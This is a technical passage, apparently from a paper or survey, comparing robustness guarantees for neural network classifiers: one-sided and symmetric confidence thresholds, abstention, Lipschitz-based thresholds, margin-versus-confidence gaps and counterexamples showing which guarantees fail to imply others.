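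This could save verification time. For the particle classifier LHC at ε = 0.001 and τ = 0.9, TwoSafe spent 38 seconds on an unnecessary symmetric proof, because its one-sided proof already implied the symmetric guarantee at ε = 0.002. TwoSafe also ran out of time on the symmetric guarantee for the activity network HAR at ε = 0.01, with τ = 0.7 and τ = 0.8. One-sided proofs at ε = 0.005 would settle both cases.

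The midpoint has to be a valid input. If the space consists only of R, inputs with different labels are at least 2 apart, so the one-sided guarantee holds at ε = 1 for every τ. But the symmetric guarantee fails at ε = 2 and τ = 0.7, because −1 and 1 both have a confidence of 0.73.

### Symmetric robustness is the abstaining definition

Take any classifier F with a confidence, and replace every prediction at or below τ with ⊥:

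$$F_\tau(x) = \begin{cases} F(x) & \text{if } \text{conf}(x) > \tau \\ \bot & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

> F satisfies the symmetric guarantee at ε and τ if and only if F_τ satisfies the abstaining definition at ε.

Two inputs within ε of each other violate the abstaining definition if they get different labels and neither label is ⊥. For F_τ, this means that F gives the two inputs different labels, both with confidence above τ, which is exactly a violation of the symmetric guarantee.

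Calzavara and colleagues objected in 2021 that the abstaining definition cannot be used to verify existing classifiers, since those were not trained to return ⊥. The equivalence answers this objection for any classifier that outputs a confidence. If TwoSafe proves that a network is symmetrically robust, then the network is also globally robust in the abstaining sense once users reject predictions with confidence at or below τ.

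A GloRo Net does not always abstain on the same inputs as F_τ, because with three or more classes the confidence can change while the margin stays the same. For example, if the scores of the animal picture change from 2, 1, 0 to 2, 1, 1, F_τ at τ = 0.6 starts to abstain. A GloRo Net that uses the same Lipschitz bound for every pair of classes abstains in both cases or in neither.

Leino and colleagues also write that their definition is operationally equivalent to answering only when the classifier is certified robust with radius ε/2. The midpoint argument shows that a classifier that abstains in this way meets the definition at ε. The converse also holds, although it may require a new underlying classifier. If an abstaining classifier meets the definition at ε, no input can be within ε/2 of two answered inputs with different labels. We can therefore build a classifier that gives each answered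 input's label to every input within ε/2 of it and labels the remaining inputs arbitrarily. This new classifier is locally robust with radius ε/2 at every answered input.

Ties can act much like ⊥, as in the artificial function that Wurm describes. With two classes, a tie is compatible with both labels. With three classes A, B and C, a tie between A and B is incompatible with C, whereas ⊥ is compatible with everything.

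### Thresholds from one Lipschitz bound

Suppose that for any two classes, the difference between their scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most K. This one number gives a valid threshold for each guarantee about labels:

| Guarantee at radius ε | Sufficient condition | For K = 1 and ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed label above a margin threshold μ | μ > Kε | μ > 1.5 |
| One-sided confidence | τ ≥ σ(Kε) | τ ≥ 0.818 |
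| Symmetric confidence | τ ≥ σ(Kε/2) | τ ≥ 0.679 |
| Abstention | ⊥ whenever the margin is at most Kε/2 | ⊥ up to 0.75 from 0 |
| Around-region | Every margin in R is above Kε | Fails for R, where margins start at 1 |
| In-region | Every margin in R is above Kε/2 | Holds for R |

A confidence above τ implies a margin above ln(τ/(1 − τ)). If τ is at least σ(Kε), that margin is above Kε, so the predicted class cannot change within the ball.

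For the symmetric version, suppose two confident inputs have different labels, a and b. The score of a minus the score of b is above ln(τ/(1 − τ)) at the first input and below −ln(τ/(1 − τ)) at the second, so it changes by more than 2 ln(τ/(1 − τ)) between them. If τ is at least σ(Kε/2), this change is more than Kε, which the Lipschitz bound rules out for inputs within ε of each other. The proof uses no midpoint, so it also works on spaces that are not convex.

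For the example, the margin and confidence thresholds are as low as possible, which need not be true of other classifiers.

The bound on differences does not imply a score tolerance. Changing the scores from (x, 0) to (1001x, 1000x) leaves every label, margin and confidence the same, but raises the smallest valid η from 1.5 to 1,501.5. Conversely, a tolerance of η on every score limits the differences to 2η. It therefore implies the one-sided guarantee at σ(2η) and the symmetric one at σ(η). For η = 1.5, these values are 0.953 and 0.818.

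The tolerance has to hold for every score. Fukuda and colleagues define robustness for one chosen output, which is enough for a controller but not for a classifier's label. For example, if class A's score is 0 and class B's score is 1000x, A's score never changes, but the label switches from A to B as x rises past 0.

A guarantee can also become weaker than necessary when a paper moves from one definition to another. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* trains for a Lipschitz condition and verifies a weaker tolerance. That tolerance should be Kε, but the paper's formula and code use K/ε. For ε below 1, the Lipschitz condition still implies the verified property, but at ε = 0.1 that property allows changes 100 times larger than Kε.

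### Margins and confidence

With two classes, a margin threshold of μ corresponds to a confidence threshold of σ(μ). With more classes, a gap opens between them. The bounds that Athavale and colleagues derived in 2024 imply that, for n classes:

- A guarantee for every class at margin ln(τ/(1 − τ)) implies the one-sided guarantee at τ.
- A one-sided guarantee at τ implies the margin guarantee only for thresholds above ln(τ/(1 − τ)) + ln(n − 1).

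For ten classes and τ = 0.9, the first margin is 2.2 and the second is 4.4. If the other nine classes are tied, an input with a margin of 3 has a confidence of only 0.69, so the one-sided guarantee would not cover it.

Casadio and colleagues examine a condition that puts the threshold on the neighbours instead, requiring the correct class to have a probability above it throughout the ball. They show that this guarantees that the label stays the same if the threshold is above 0.5. With a lower threshold, the label may change. If the threshold is 0.35, for example, the correct class could have a probability of 0.40 while another class has 0.45.

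### Implications that fail

Each row below gives a counterexample. The scores are (x, 0) and ε is 1.5 unless the row gives different values. The first counterexample is from the 2026 paper by Athavale and colleagues.

| This guarantee | does not imply | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric at τ = 0.75 | One-sided at τ = 0.75 | 1.1 has label A with confidence just above 0.75, but −0.4 has label B |
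| Symmetric at ε = 1.2 and τ = 0.75 | One-sided at ε = 0.6 and τ = 0.75 | Let the score of A be 10x for positive x and x otherwise. Confident inputs with different labels are more than 1.2 apart, but 0.2 has confidence 0.88 and −0.1 has the other label |
| Tolerance of 1.5 | Symmetric at τ = 0.6 | −0.7 and 0.7 both have confidence 0.67 and have different labels |
| Naive | Any finite tolerance | With scores (eˣ, 0), the label is always A, but the first score can change by any amount within ε |
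| In-region on R | Symmetric at τ = 0.6 | −0.7 and 0.7 again, since both are outside R |
| Symmetric at τ = 0.7 | In-region on the interval from −1 to 1 | −0.1 and 0.1 have different labels and low confidence |
| Symmetric at τ = 0.68 | A small vulnerable share | If all inputs fall between 0.8 and 1.4, every one is confident and every one is vulnerable |
| A vulnerable share of zero | Symmetric at τ = 0.99 | With scores (100x, 0) and all inputs between 2 and 10, none is vulnerable, but −0.1 and 0.1 have different labels with confidence above 0.99 |

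Some of these pairs can be compared if every input in a region has confidence above τ. The symmetric guarantee then implies in-region robustness for that region, and the one-sided guarantee implies around-region robustness. The lowest confidence in R is 0.73, so a symmetric guarantee at τ = 0.7 implies the in-region result in the first table.

When the distribution is known, the one-sided guarantee limits the vulnerable share to at most the probability that confidence is at or below τ. In the example, both are 15% at τ = 0.818. The symmetric guarantee does not set this limit. At τ = 0.679, 15% of inputs are vulnerable, but only 7.5% have confidence at or below τ.

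Sampling gives only a lower limit on a threshold, because the threshold has to be higher than the confidence of every violation, and a sample can miss those with the highest confidence. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compared such limits with the true minimum for one digit network. In one comparison, the threshold was the margin needed to keep a 2 from being classified as a 3 when a small square at the centre turns black. Sampling gave a threshold about a third as high as the correct one.

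Tests at single inputs can also give different results. Casadio and colleagues note that random perturbations can reveal a violation that an attack misses, and vice versa.

Even when one property does not imply another, a tool for checking one may be able to check both. Wurm proves that for ReLU networks and L∞ distance, one can convert a question about whether a label is stable around a given input into one about a score tolerance, and back, in linear time. The conversion changes the network, so it does not make the two properties equivalent for the original network.

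### What one prediction tells a user

Suppose a user receives a prediction and knows that someone may have changed the input by up to ε. The table shows what each guarantee then implies about the original input.

| Guarantee | What the user needs to know | What follows about the original input |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Nothing more | It had the same label |
| Score tolerance η | The scores | Each score was within η of the one received. If the margin is above 2η, the label was the same |
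| One-sided confidence | Confidence is above τ | It had the same label |
| Symmetric confidence | Confidence is above τ | It had the same label or a confidence of at most τ |
| Abstaining definition | The output is not ⊥ | It had the same label or got ⊥ |
| Around-region | The received input is in R | It had the same label |
| In-region | Both inputs are in R | It had the same label |
| Vulnerable share p | The original was a random draw from the stated distribution | Before the user sees the prediction, the chance that the label is unchanged is at least 1 − p |

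If the example classifier receives 1.1, it returns A with confidence 0.75. The one-sided guarantee at 0.818 does not apply, and the original could have been −0.4, which has label B. The symmetric guarantee at 0.679 applies, but it does not rule out −0.4, because the confidence there is only 0.60. In-region robustness would rule out −0.4 only if the user knew that the original was in R. If the classifier instead receives 2, its confidence is 0.88, so the one-sided guarantee ensures that the original also had label A.
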